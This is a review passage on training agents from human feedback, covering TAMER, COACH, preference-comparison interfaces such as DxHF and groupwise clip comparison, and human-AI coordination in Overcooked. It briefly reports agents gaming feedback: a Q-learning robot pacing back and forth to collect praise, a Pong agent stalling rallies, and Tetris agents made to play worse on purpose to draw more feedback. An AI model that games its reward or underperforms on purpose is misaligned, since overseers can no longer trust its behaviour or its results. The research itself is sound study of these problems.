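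TAMER normally tries a new action only when criticism has lowered the predicted reward for its current choice below that of another action. This causes problems if trainers prefer to praise. If every prediction starts at zero and the agent first chooses a mediocre action, mild praise meant to encourage it will raise that action's prediction above zero, and the agent will choose it again. Unless the trainer starts to criticise that action, the agent may never try a better one.

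### Does feedback depend on what the agent already does?

TAMER works most simply if a trainer always gives the same feedback for the same action in the same situation. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers don't do this, because people probably expect more as an agent improves, but they didn't test it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

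Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog made a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the participant set a slider between −50 (labelled as punishment) and 50 (labelled as praise and treats).

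Each dog took its usual route twice, then took the detour on the third walk regardless of the feedback it had received. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of the third walk, when all participants were judging the same action in the same place.

They expected feedback to follow the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

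Q is the return from taking the action and then behaving as usual, and V is the return from behaving as usual throughout. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best path 10. The table compares the resulting advantages with the average feedback.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour in the example | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
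| Bad | 0 to 6: +6 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | 6 to 6: 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | 10 to 6: −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the detour when the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Feedback to the bad dog differed significantly from feedback to each of the other two dogs (p < 0.01), so a single fixed score for each action doesn't describe these trainers well.

The advantage formula doesn't fit perfectly either. It predicts neutral feedback for an alright dog that does what it always does, yet this dog's average feedback was the most negative, although not significantly more negative than the good dog's. Participants may have been comparing it with the best path, or losing patience with a dog that hadn't improved. The labels may have influenced them too, since they knew before their dog took a step that it was supposed to be "bad". MacGlashan and colleagues don't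 report how many people took part, and responses varied widely within each group.

### Can the agent get people to give more feedback?

The dog experiment measured whether feedback was positive or negative, while *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) examined how often people give it. University students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In one experiment, 27 students knew the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. People can apparently give usable feedback without thinking of themselves as teachers.

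In the other experiment, some agents deliberately made worse moves when their trainer stopped giving feedback. The researchers hoped this would attract the trainer's attention and that the extra feedback would help the agents learn. Agents in one comparison group always made the move they rated best. Agents in another made bad moves on a schedule copied from someone else's session, so the timing was unrelated to their own trainer's silence.

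Across all participants, the frequency of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the agents that never misbehaved on purpose learned best. Knox, Glass and colleagues then kept only the trainers whose agents had reached a reasonable standard. Among these, those whose silence led to bad moves gave somewhat more feedback than those with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The researchers conclude that an agent can get more feedback by behaving worse, but the evidence is weak because they found the difference only after dropping more than half of the participants.

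The study also shows how uneven the results of human training can be. After 720 moves, 47 of the 79 agents could clear more than 100 lines per game, 23 cleared at most one, and the other nine fell in between. Some of the failures may be due to the deliberate bad moves, but the averages from the earlier Tetris study do not show how often training may fail.

### COACH: judging an action against current behaviour

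MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for trainers like those in the dog experiment. They called it COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". COACH has no model that predicts feedback. It changes the policy directly, using

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, f is the feedback, α is the learning rate, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more probable and negative feedback makes it less probable. Without feedback, the policy stays as it is.

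An example shows how this differs from TAMER. A trainer teaches a robot to stay still when it sees a ball, at first by pressing the praise button several times. TAMER learns to predict 4 points of praise for staying and 2 for moving forward. Once the robot stays reliably, the trainer presses the button only once each time it does, which gives 1 point. If TAMER corrects half of its error after each signal, its prediction for staying drops to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5 and then to 2.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = 1.75.

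For COACH, suppose the robot stays 88% of the time at first, the policy turns preferences into probabilities with the same formula as the noisy-rational model, and the learning rate is 0.5. The results are as follows.

| | Before | After one weaker reward | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER's prediction for staying | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| TAMER's prediction for moving | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TAMER's choice | Stay | Stay | Move |
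| COACH's probability of staying | 88% | 89% | 90% |

A trainer praises a robot twice for staying, but more weakly the second time. Under TAMER, the robot now moves, because the weaker praise lowers the predicted value of staying. COACH makes staying more likely because the feedback was positive. If the trainer had stopped giving feedback, neither method would have unlearned the action. Knox and Stone deliberately made TAMER skip the update when there is no feedback, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped watching.

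COACH's interpretation is wrong for a trainer who uses the button as a fixed scale, giving, for example, 4 points for an excellent action and 1 for a barely acceptable one. TAMER would learn which action was better once it had tried both. COACH would make the barely acceptable action more likely each time the trainer praised it, and might take a long time to try the better one.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They trained it with TAMER to stay when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed, but it moved forward after a single weaker reward for staying.

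### Five behaviours on a robot

The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The robot learned all five target behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. It learned three of them with TAMER, including following the ball, but not the two that combined simpler skills.

In one of these, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, and afterwards did the same with the cylinder. When trained with TAMER, the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and later drifted off course.

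The trainer taught the other combined behaviour with a method from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave +4. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. COACH achieved this with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of earlier actions that lets one signal affect all of them. For ordinary feedback, an action's weight halved in less than half a second, but for +4 this took nearly four minutes, longer than the whole training session. TAMER had no equivalent, so its failure here doesn't show that it misinterpreted the praise.

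The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the strategies it supports. The case study therefore shows what COACH can do with an expert trainer, but not how well ordinary users would train the same robot.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to neural networks, calling the new version Deep COACH. COACH had relied on image features that the researchers wrote by hand for the ball and cylinder. Deep COACH first learned to compress images from Minecraft without human feedback, then kept that part of the network fixed while a person trained the rest. It also stored short stretches of behaviour that ended in feedback, so it could learn from each signal several times. Agents learned tasks from the game's images in 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback.

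The theory requires the agent to choose its actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but an agent that keeps switching between actions is hard to judge. To make training easier, Arumugam and colleagues had Deep COACH always take the most probable action, as COACH did on the TurtleBot.

### When learning converges

A learning method *converges* if its policy eventually stops changing, but that policy can still be a bad one. Q-learning, for example, can converge on reward hacking if it treats praise as a reward to collect. A robot that gets +1 for each step towards a door and nothing for a step away can collect more reward by walking back and forth than by going through.

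TAMER avoids this loop because it chooses each action using only the feedback predicted for that action. Knox and Stone argue that it will choose the actions the trainer prefers if its predictions rank actions in the same order as the trainer's feedback does, though they don't prove that it converges. The order can change when the trainer's standards rise or praise weakens. The predictions can also be wrong if the model is too simple to distinguish two situations, as may have happened with the ball and the cylinder.

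MacGlashan and colleagues show that learning with COACH converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average or differs from it by an amount that depends only on the situation. In theory, therefore, a trainer who is equally generous about every action in a situation does no lasting harm. However, nobody can calculate the exact advantage by watching a robot, because that would require knowing the robot's policy.

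Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found another problem with the original COACH: it doesn't discount later feedback, so it treats a distant reward as equal to an immediate one. Suppose one route gives a reward of 5 at the first step, another gives 10 at the fifth, and the discount factor is 0.8. The later reward is worth only 10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1, so the agent should take the 5. If the trainer's feedback matches these rewards, the original COACH will learn to wait for the 10.

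Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by the discount for that step. They prove that it converges when the trainer's feedback is the immediate reward, the advantage, or 1 for the correct action and 0 for any other. Each proof assumes that the trainer uses one of these schemes consistently. Thomaz and colleagues' participants mixed feedback with guidance and stopped giving one kind of reward partway through, so none of the proofs applies to them.

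### Voices, gestures and newer questions

People react to an agent in ways other than pressing a button. Knox, Glass and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people changed how they talked to a robot depending on how well it had been doing, which fits the idea that feedback depends on current behaviour. They also cite work by Thomaz and Cakmak, whose participants often took an object away before the robot had finished acting on it. This may have meant that the rest of the action was pointless, but a program that records only button presses would not register the removal.

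In principle, TAMER can use any signal that a computer can turn into a number, including a gesture or a facial expression, but the conversion is difficult. A person may smile because the robot succeeded or because it dropped the cake, and an agent that counted both smiles as praise would learn to repeat the mistake. The experiments on Sophie, TAMER and COACH used a mouse, keys, a slider or a game controller, so their findings about timing and positive bias may not hold for facial expressions.

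More recently, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) considered whether a robot's appearance affects the feedback it gets, in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. Earlier work found that people praise more than they punish, which can keep a robot from reaching the best behaviour. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay hypothesise that a cute robot makes this bias stronger. If they are right, two robots with the same policy could get different feedback for the same mistake. None of the algorithms above accounts for that, and designers of social robots would have to weigh an appealing appearance against how well people can train the robot.

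All of these experiments used small tasks and short sessions. Knox and Stone told some of their Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Many of the trainers knew more about computers than the typical buyer of a household robot would. Sophie's trainers rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, and 15 of the 19 Mountain Car trainers had a computer science background.

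Several earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, and short sessions make it especially hard to tell why. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer may be satisfied with the agent or tired. Researchers could separate these explanations in a longer study by having a well-trained agent suddenly make a new mistake. A satisfied trainer should react to it quickly, while a tired one might not respond.

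## Experiments on the interfaces for comparing an agent's behaviour

A person who trains an agent with positive and negative feedback judges one action at a time, often in a hurry. In a preference comparison, the person has time to look at two examples of the agent's behaviour before answering. But the choice of which examples to show, how to show them and what to ask can change both the answers and the agent that learns from them.

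### Pairs of short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the interface that later researchers usually take as their baseline. It showed a person two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. The person could choose either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't tell. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded the "can't tell" answers. The program then fitted a reward model with the noisy-rational formula, but assumed one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

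The people comparing the clips were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per pair, and 30 minutes to five hours per task. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results were mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, training on people's answers worked better than training on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

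The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences*, describes the backflip as simple to judge but hard to specify.

People comparing clips of an agent's behaviour needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to length. The researchers therefore used the shortest length at which this proportion held. A four-legged robot learned better from people's answers than from simulated answers based on the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

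The program trained three reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Timing also mattered. In a test that collected all its simulated answers at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to keep rallies going endlessly, avoiding lost points without trying to score. These experiments showed that comparisons could work with a reasonable amount of human effort, but each result with real people comes from a single training run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

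### Five places to change an interface

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides the path from an agent's behaviour to a person's answer into five stages. Shi calls this a reference model, a common scheme for describing different interfaces. The table shows the five stages for the paired clips.

| Stage | What happens | In the 2017 interface |
|---|---|---|
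| Data sampling | The program selects behaviour to show | Pairs on which the reward models disagree |
| Visual transformation | The program turns the behaviour into something a person can judge | Short videos |
| Interactive display | The screen lets the person move between an overview and the details | None |
| Analysis and interaction | The person explores and compares before answering | Watching both clips |
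| Feedback | The program turns the answer into training data | One preference per pair |

Shi's own entry for the first stage is "random samples", but Christiano and colleagues used random pairs only as a comparison.

Changing how people compare replies can require a change in how the reward model is trained. For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, annotators ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, so it produces much more data than a single comparison. But each reply appears in several pairs, so the developers had to process all the pairs from one prompt together to keep the reward model from overfitting.

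The reference model is a classification, and Shi reports no test of whether designers who use it build better interfaces. It does help readers interpret experiments. Shi's two case studies cover interfaces that Shi helped design, and each interface changes several stages at once. When such an interface outperforms the paired clips, the comparison alone can't show which change was responsible.

### Judging groups of robot movements

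The first case study is *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), in which people compare two groups of clips instead of two single clips. Each clip shows a simulated robot moving, and the program stores the movement as joint angles and positions over time. To measure how alike two movements are, the program uses *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or squeezes one recording in time until it matches the other as closely as possible. Two hops can therefore count as similar even if one is slower.

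The program then builds a tree of groups. Each movement starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The screen shows the tree as a round chart, with single movements in the innermost segments and larger groups in each layer further out. Clicking an outer segment selects every movement in that group. Grey lines across the middle of the chart suggest comparisons, and coloured lines mark those the person has already made. The chart leaves out the predicted rewards so that people don't simply agree with the program.

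Kompatscher and colleagues also tried plotting the movements as dots on a flat map, using two standard techniques called PCA and t-SNE. Users would then have had to find and outline the groups themselves. In ten test cases, the groups from the tree were more uniform in their true reward than clusters on either map. (Shi's 2026 summary names t-SNE as part of the method, although the original paper rejects it.)

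After selecting two groups, the person watches the clips, removes any that don't belong, and decides which group is closer to the goal. If the groups have m and n members, the program creates max(m, n) training pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Groups of six and four produce six pairs. Pairing each clip with every clip in the other group would produce 24, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

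One judgement about groups can mislabel some of the pairs. Suppose the clips in one group have returns of 9, 8 and 3, and those in the other have returns of 5, 4 and 2. The first group is better on average, but if the program pairs the 3 with the 5, it records the wrong preference. For this reason the suggestions favour groups that are uniform inside and different from each other. The program ranks possible comparisons by

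score = V_between / (r × V_within)

Here V is the disagreement among three reward models, averaged over pairs of clips from different groups or from the same group, and r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller. With the same disagreement, two groups of eight clips each score twice as high as a group of eight and a group of four.

The paper's main result is a 69% rise in final returns, measured with simulated users on six tasks, with the rewards rescaled so they could be averaged. The simulated user that worked with groups chose them by their true average rewards, which gave it a clearer overview than a person can get from watching clips. It also produced an average of 690 pairs, compared with 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed every method the same number of pairs, the advantage over single comparisons was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).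 Under this condition, groups that the program chose alone did worse than single comparisons. This suggests that choosing varied comparisons matters, and that extra pairs are a poor substitute for variety.

### What the 60% improvement measured

The team also tested the interface with ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work. Each tried both interfaces, in varying order, on the one-legged robot. The team asked them to prefer clips in which the robot moved to the right and, if two clips were about equal, to choose the one in which the robot's centre was higher. With each interface, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds, and the program retrained the robot after each round.

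*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a press notice from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that robots performed "up to 60% better". After training, the robots' average true reward was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, a difference of 60.9%. "Up to" is misleading because the figure is a difference between averages, not the largest improvement.

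The group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten sessions, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that its advantage is statistically significant. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the group interface would occur by chance about 17% of the time. One robot also scored over 2,500, nearly a quarter of the total for all ten sessions with groups.

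Participants produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time with the group interface. This figure counts the pairs that the program generated, not the decisions people made, so one judgement about two groups of eight counts as eight preferences. Of these pairs, 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for single comparisons.

The participants, who were experts and had a 30-minute introduction, rated the group interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. Even the participant who trained the best robot found comparing single pairs less demanding. The designers recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round. The extra difficulty may be worthwhile for a specialist who wants to teach a robot something unusual; the researchers themselves taught the one-legged robot a double backflip in about 35 minutes. The study gives little reason to expect the same benefit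 for people who have never trained an agent.

### Breaking replies into claims

Two chatbot replies take longer to compare than two robot clips, and people may skim or forget parts of them. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) addresses this by splitting each reply into short claims. For example, a sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. GPT-4 splits the replies and is instructed to keep to the original words.

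A second model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. The program also compares the claims from the two replies and draws lines labelled with a keyword between those with similar meanings. Pointing at a keyword highlights the linked claims and the sentences they came from. The original replies stay available, and annotators open the list of claims with a button.

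Shi and colleagues first tested the idea with simulated annotators. A language model scored each whole reply or each claim for helpfulness, and the noisy-rational formula turned the scores into choices. Scoring claims helped most when the rationality parameter, b, was low. Part of this benefit for unreliable annotators may come from the arithmetic, because the paper's formula adds up the claims' scores, although the text describes the result as an average. If two whole replies score 0.8 and 0.6, an annotator with b = 2 picks the better one 60% of the time. If each reply contains ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the annotator picks the better one 98% of the time.

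Shi and colleagues' experiment with people is stronger evidence. They recruited 160 native English speakers online, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person chose the more helpful reply in five pairs shown with DxHF and five shown in a plain side-by-side display. The order of the interfaces varied. Participants chose the reply that the researchers counted as correct 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain display, a significant difference (p = 0.03). On average, they took 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF.

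That is about one more correct answer for every 21 comparisons, for more than six minutes of extra work. Asking more people can also improve accuracy. If three annotators each had a 61.6% chance of being right and made independent errors, their majority would be right 67% of the time, but this would triple the labour. DxHF seems to require less labour on these assumptions, although annotators who find the same pair confusing won't make independent errors.

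The difference between the interfaces was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty. These participants made up most of the sample.

"Correct" here means matching the choice in a public dataset of earlier human judgements collected by Anthropic, so someone with a good reason to prefer the other reply would count as wrong. Shi and colleagues report that answers with DxHF were closer to the consensus. This is useful if annotators differ because they read carelessly, but if they differ because they want different things from a chatbot, pushing them towards consensus removes information.

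The experiment also used only ten pairs of replies, chosen to avoid specialist topics and large differences in length. The result could therefore depend on a few pairs that suited the interface, although with 160 participants it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual people.

Another 36 people tried DxHF with and without its main features. Their answers agreed with the dataset 66.7% of the time with the full version (72 of 108 answers), 65.7% without the links (71 of 108) and about 63% without the relevance shading (68 of 108). The one-answer difference between the first two is no evidence that the links improve accuracy, although participants rated the full version most useful.

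The interface isn't suitable for judging tone, style or how well a reply holds together. One participant warned that analysing the claims can mislead people who don't also read the whole text. The models that split and shade the text may also draw attention to the wrong things. Annotators can check the original, but if they always did, the interface wouldn't reduce how much they read.

### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

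Both interfaces try to make comparisons easier. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change the criterion people use to compare, so that their answers fit the rule the algorithm assumes, whether summed reward or regret.

Participants learned the delivery game that Knox and colleagues had used. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost one or two for each move. Coins and roadblocks also changed the score slightly. Participants then compared short paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried three interventions, each with a control group.

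In the first experiment, the screen displayed the summed reward or the regret of each path, but participants were not told to use it. The computer can only display these values if it already has the true reward, so the experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all.

In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on 12 pairs with feedback, then judged 50 new pairs without it. The final question also changed. People trained on summed reward had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and people trained on regret had to say which had the highest "biggest possible final score". The experiment therefore tested the training and the new wording together.

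The third intervention changed only the question participants were asked. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage preferences based on summed reward, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage preferences based on regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how well each rule predicted the answers, compared with the control group.

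| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Slightly, but not significantly |

In the other game, participants steered a spaceship and had to learn a new set of rewards. Those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on summed reward, and were less confident that they could calculate the quantity they had been taught. The researchers suggest that calculating regret tired them out. The control group's answers also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for training to have an effect.

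Questions can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge paths by change in expected return, which counts luck, but the answers moved significantly closer to regret and only slightly towards change in expected return.

Training people to use summed reward made their answers more predictable under that rule, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to good behaviour less often than those learned from the control group's answers. The researchers attribute this to summed reward's problem with constants added to every step. Training people to use regret made their answers fit that rule more closely and also produced better agents.

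The training and question experiments were small, and their p-values are probably too low. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual answers from only nine or ten people per group, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of attention or understanding. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Teaching regret may have helped people understand the game, but the uneven removals also make the groups harder to compare.

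### Does the training change what people want?

These interventions adjust people to the algorithm, although alignment usually aims for the reverse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. Similarly, a survey designer might ask about "income last month" instead of "income" so that everyone answers the same question.

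The experiments fit this reply but can't confirm it. The researchers taught every participant how many points each event was worth, so nobody brought a personal goal that the training could have altered. The best evidence of the participants' own views is a survey after the training, which asked how much they agreed with the rule on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained on summed reward rated their agreement at 4.2, and those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Many in the first group had apparently followed the rule without being persuaded by it. This supports the claim that people can change what they express without changing their opinions. An algorithm that treated the answers they gave while following the rule as sincere judgements would therefore misread them.

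When a company pays annotators to apply a rule, it is less of a worry that users end up doing the developer's work, because the people who later use the agent don't have to learn the rule. Where people's ordinary answers already fit regret better than summed reward, an algorithm that assumes regret makes more sense. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that learning with summed reward is simpler, but that simplicity benefits developers.

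A test of their reply would need participants with goals of their own. For example, each person could weigh time against scenery differently when choosing a walking route home. Before any training, participants would choose between complete routes with the same start and end and no element of chance. Summed reward and regret predict the same choice for such routes, so the answers would reveal people's goals without favouring either rule. The researchers would then randomly assign people to training on summed reward, training on regret or no training, and have everyone compare short sections of routes.

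If the reply is correct, the groups should differ in how they compare the sections, but their choices between complete routes should stay the same, both immediately and some weeks later. If those choices also shifted with the type of training, the training would have changed what people wanted. The researchers could then train a route planner on each person's answers and have that person compare it with a planner trained on answers given without training, without being told which is which. If people rejected the first planner even though their goals had not changed, the training would have made their answers less useful for their intended purpose.

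## Experiments in which people work alongside a learned agent

In the teaching experiments, a person watched an agent and judged it. When the two share a task, the person's moves also affect the result, and the agent has to adapt to them. Most shared-task experiments use cooperative games, in which both players receive the same score and researchers can swap one agent for another without changing the task.

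### Training with a copy of itself

*Self-play* is the usual way to train an agent for a two-player game without using human players. The agent repeatedly plays with a copy of itself and learns from the results. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that this success doesn't carry over to cooperation.

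Human error helps the agent in a competitive game but hurts it in a cooperative one. In a competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's strongest reply, so it might choose a move that guarantees 3 points and get 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it plans for its partner's best move, so it might choose a move worth 8 points with a perfect partner and get 1 if the partner does something else.

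An agent trained with a copy of itself can coordinate badly with a human partner even when the human makes no mistakes. Many tasks have several good ways to divide the work, and the two copies settle on one of them, which researchers call a *convention*. In the card game Hanabi, agents that had trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would have no way of guessing.

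Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game set in a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They have limited time, so they score less when they block each other or do the same job twice.

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. When a person started to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for that person to deliver soup from the top pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues report these as informal observations, not measured results.

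### A training partner imitated from people

To address this, the researchers trained the agent with a more human-like partner. For each of five kitchens, they recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people and split the recordings into two sets. They used one set to build a program that imitated the players' moves, then trained the agent alongside it with reinforcement learning. They built a second imitator from the other set and used it only for testing. The imitators were crude, and some got stuck walking into the other cook, so the researchers made them take a random action whenever this happened.

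In simulation, self-play agents scored highly with their own copies but far lower with the test imitation of a person. The agent trained with an imitated person scored much higher with the test imitation. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, who each played in all five kitchens with one of three partners: a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had learned by playing together, or the agent trained with the imitation.

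The imitation-trained agent earned the highest scores in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the imitations couldn't do. If so, a team's score partly measures how well the person makes up for the agent's shortcomings.

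The new agent lacked a clear advantage only in the two kitchens where the imitation played worst, which suggests that the quality of the imitation matters. However, an imitation also behaves more randomly than a copy does, so the agent encounters more situations in training, and this variety might help even if the imitation isn't much like a person. Carroll and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because training in a population should also add variety and didn't solve the problem. But their population training didn't force its members to differ from one another, so it is a weak test of whether variety helps.

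### Partners that play differently

*Fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, creates varied training partners without recordings of people. Researchers run self-play several times from different random starting points, so that the pairs settle on different conventions. They keep the finished agents along with earlier, less skilled versions of each. The final agent trains with partners drawn at random from this collection and has to work out from each partner's moves how to cooperate.

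Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, point out that this approach, by training for the highest average score, can favour an agent that fails with some partners. An agent that scores 100 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth averages 90, so it ranks above one that scores 85 with all ten, even though it is useless to anyone who plays like the tenth partner. The paper's method, COLE, measures how well each strategy in the collection cooperates with the others and concentrates training on the ones that are hard to work with.

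In a study by Li and colleagues with 130 people, participants preferred COLE to the alternatives on several ratings, including teamwork and mutual understanding. The higher scores that Li and colleagues highlight come from tests with unfamiliar agents and with an imitation of human play, so they are weaker evidence that people score higher when they play with COLE.

### Partners with hidden preferences

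The partners in these collections differ in convention and skill, but all of them learned to maximise the game's score, and real players may have other aims. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen in which players can make onion soup or tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is faster to make, and every agent in a fictitious co-play collection learned to make only that. When a person who preferred tomatoes put some in a pot, the final agent, which had trained with that collection, added onions and spoiled the soup.

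Their method, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play* (HSP), gives training partners reward functions of their own. Each one is a weighted sum of events in the game, for example

hidden reward = w₁ × tomatoes picked up + w₂ × onions picked up + w₃ × soups delivered + …

The program picks the weights at random. A partner with a large w₁ and a negative w₂ will fetch tomatoes even though this lowers the team's score. The researchers remove partners that behave almost identically and add others that pursue the ordinary score. The final agent then trains with the resulting 36 partners to maximize the ordinary score.

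Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a sensible strategy under some hidden reward function. A similar flexibility kept Armstrong and Mindermann's observer from inferring a person's goals from behaviour, but it does no harm here because the agent only needs to train with the behaviour, whatever the goal behind it. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to their partner, and in practice a designer has to list the events that people might care about.

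The researchers tested HSP with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. Participants first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then tried to score as many points as possible. They ranked HSP above three agents trained with other varied collections, including fictitious co-play. All four agents scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens, but HSP scored significantly higher in the hardest onion-only kitchen, where it passed more onions across the counter. The table shows averages from the scoring stage in the two kitchens with tomatoes.

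| Measure | Three other agents | HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ingredients the agent added to a pot with tomatoes | 0.37–0.41 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes the agent correctly added to such a pot | 0 | 1.41 |
| Score when the person preferred onions | 325–344 | 340 |
| Score in the other kitchen, with three pots | 317–324 | 383 |

HSP learned to help people who liked tomatoes and lost almost no performance with those who preferred onions. Its advantage over the other agents was far larger with a scripted partner that repeatedly put tomatoes in the pot, where HSP scored 278 and the others scored between 16 and 23. A person who sees the soup spoiled can switch to onions, so scores with people may not show how badly an agent follows their preferences. For this reason, Yu and colleagues treat participants' judgements as their main measure.

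Their results also show how much scores depend on careful training. When they retrained the earlier methods, scores with a program imitating a person in one kitchen rose from the best published figure of 141 to over 280, while HSP reached 300. Better training therefore raised scores there much more than switching to HSP did, so scores from separate papers can't be used to rank the methods.

### Generated partners

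Even 36 partners may not include one who plays like a particular person. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a program that can produce any number of new partners. One neural network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that describe how a player behaves. A second network uses this list and the game so far to output the player's next action. Giving the second network a new list creates a new partner, whose style may fall between two recorded ones. The final agent trains with a newly generated partner in every game.

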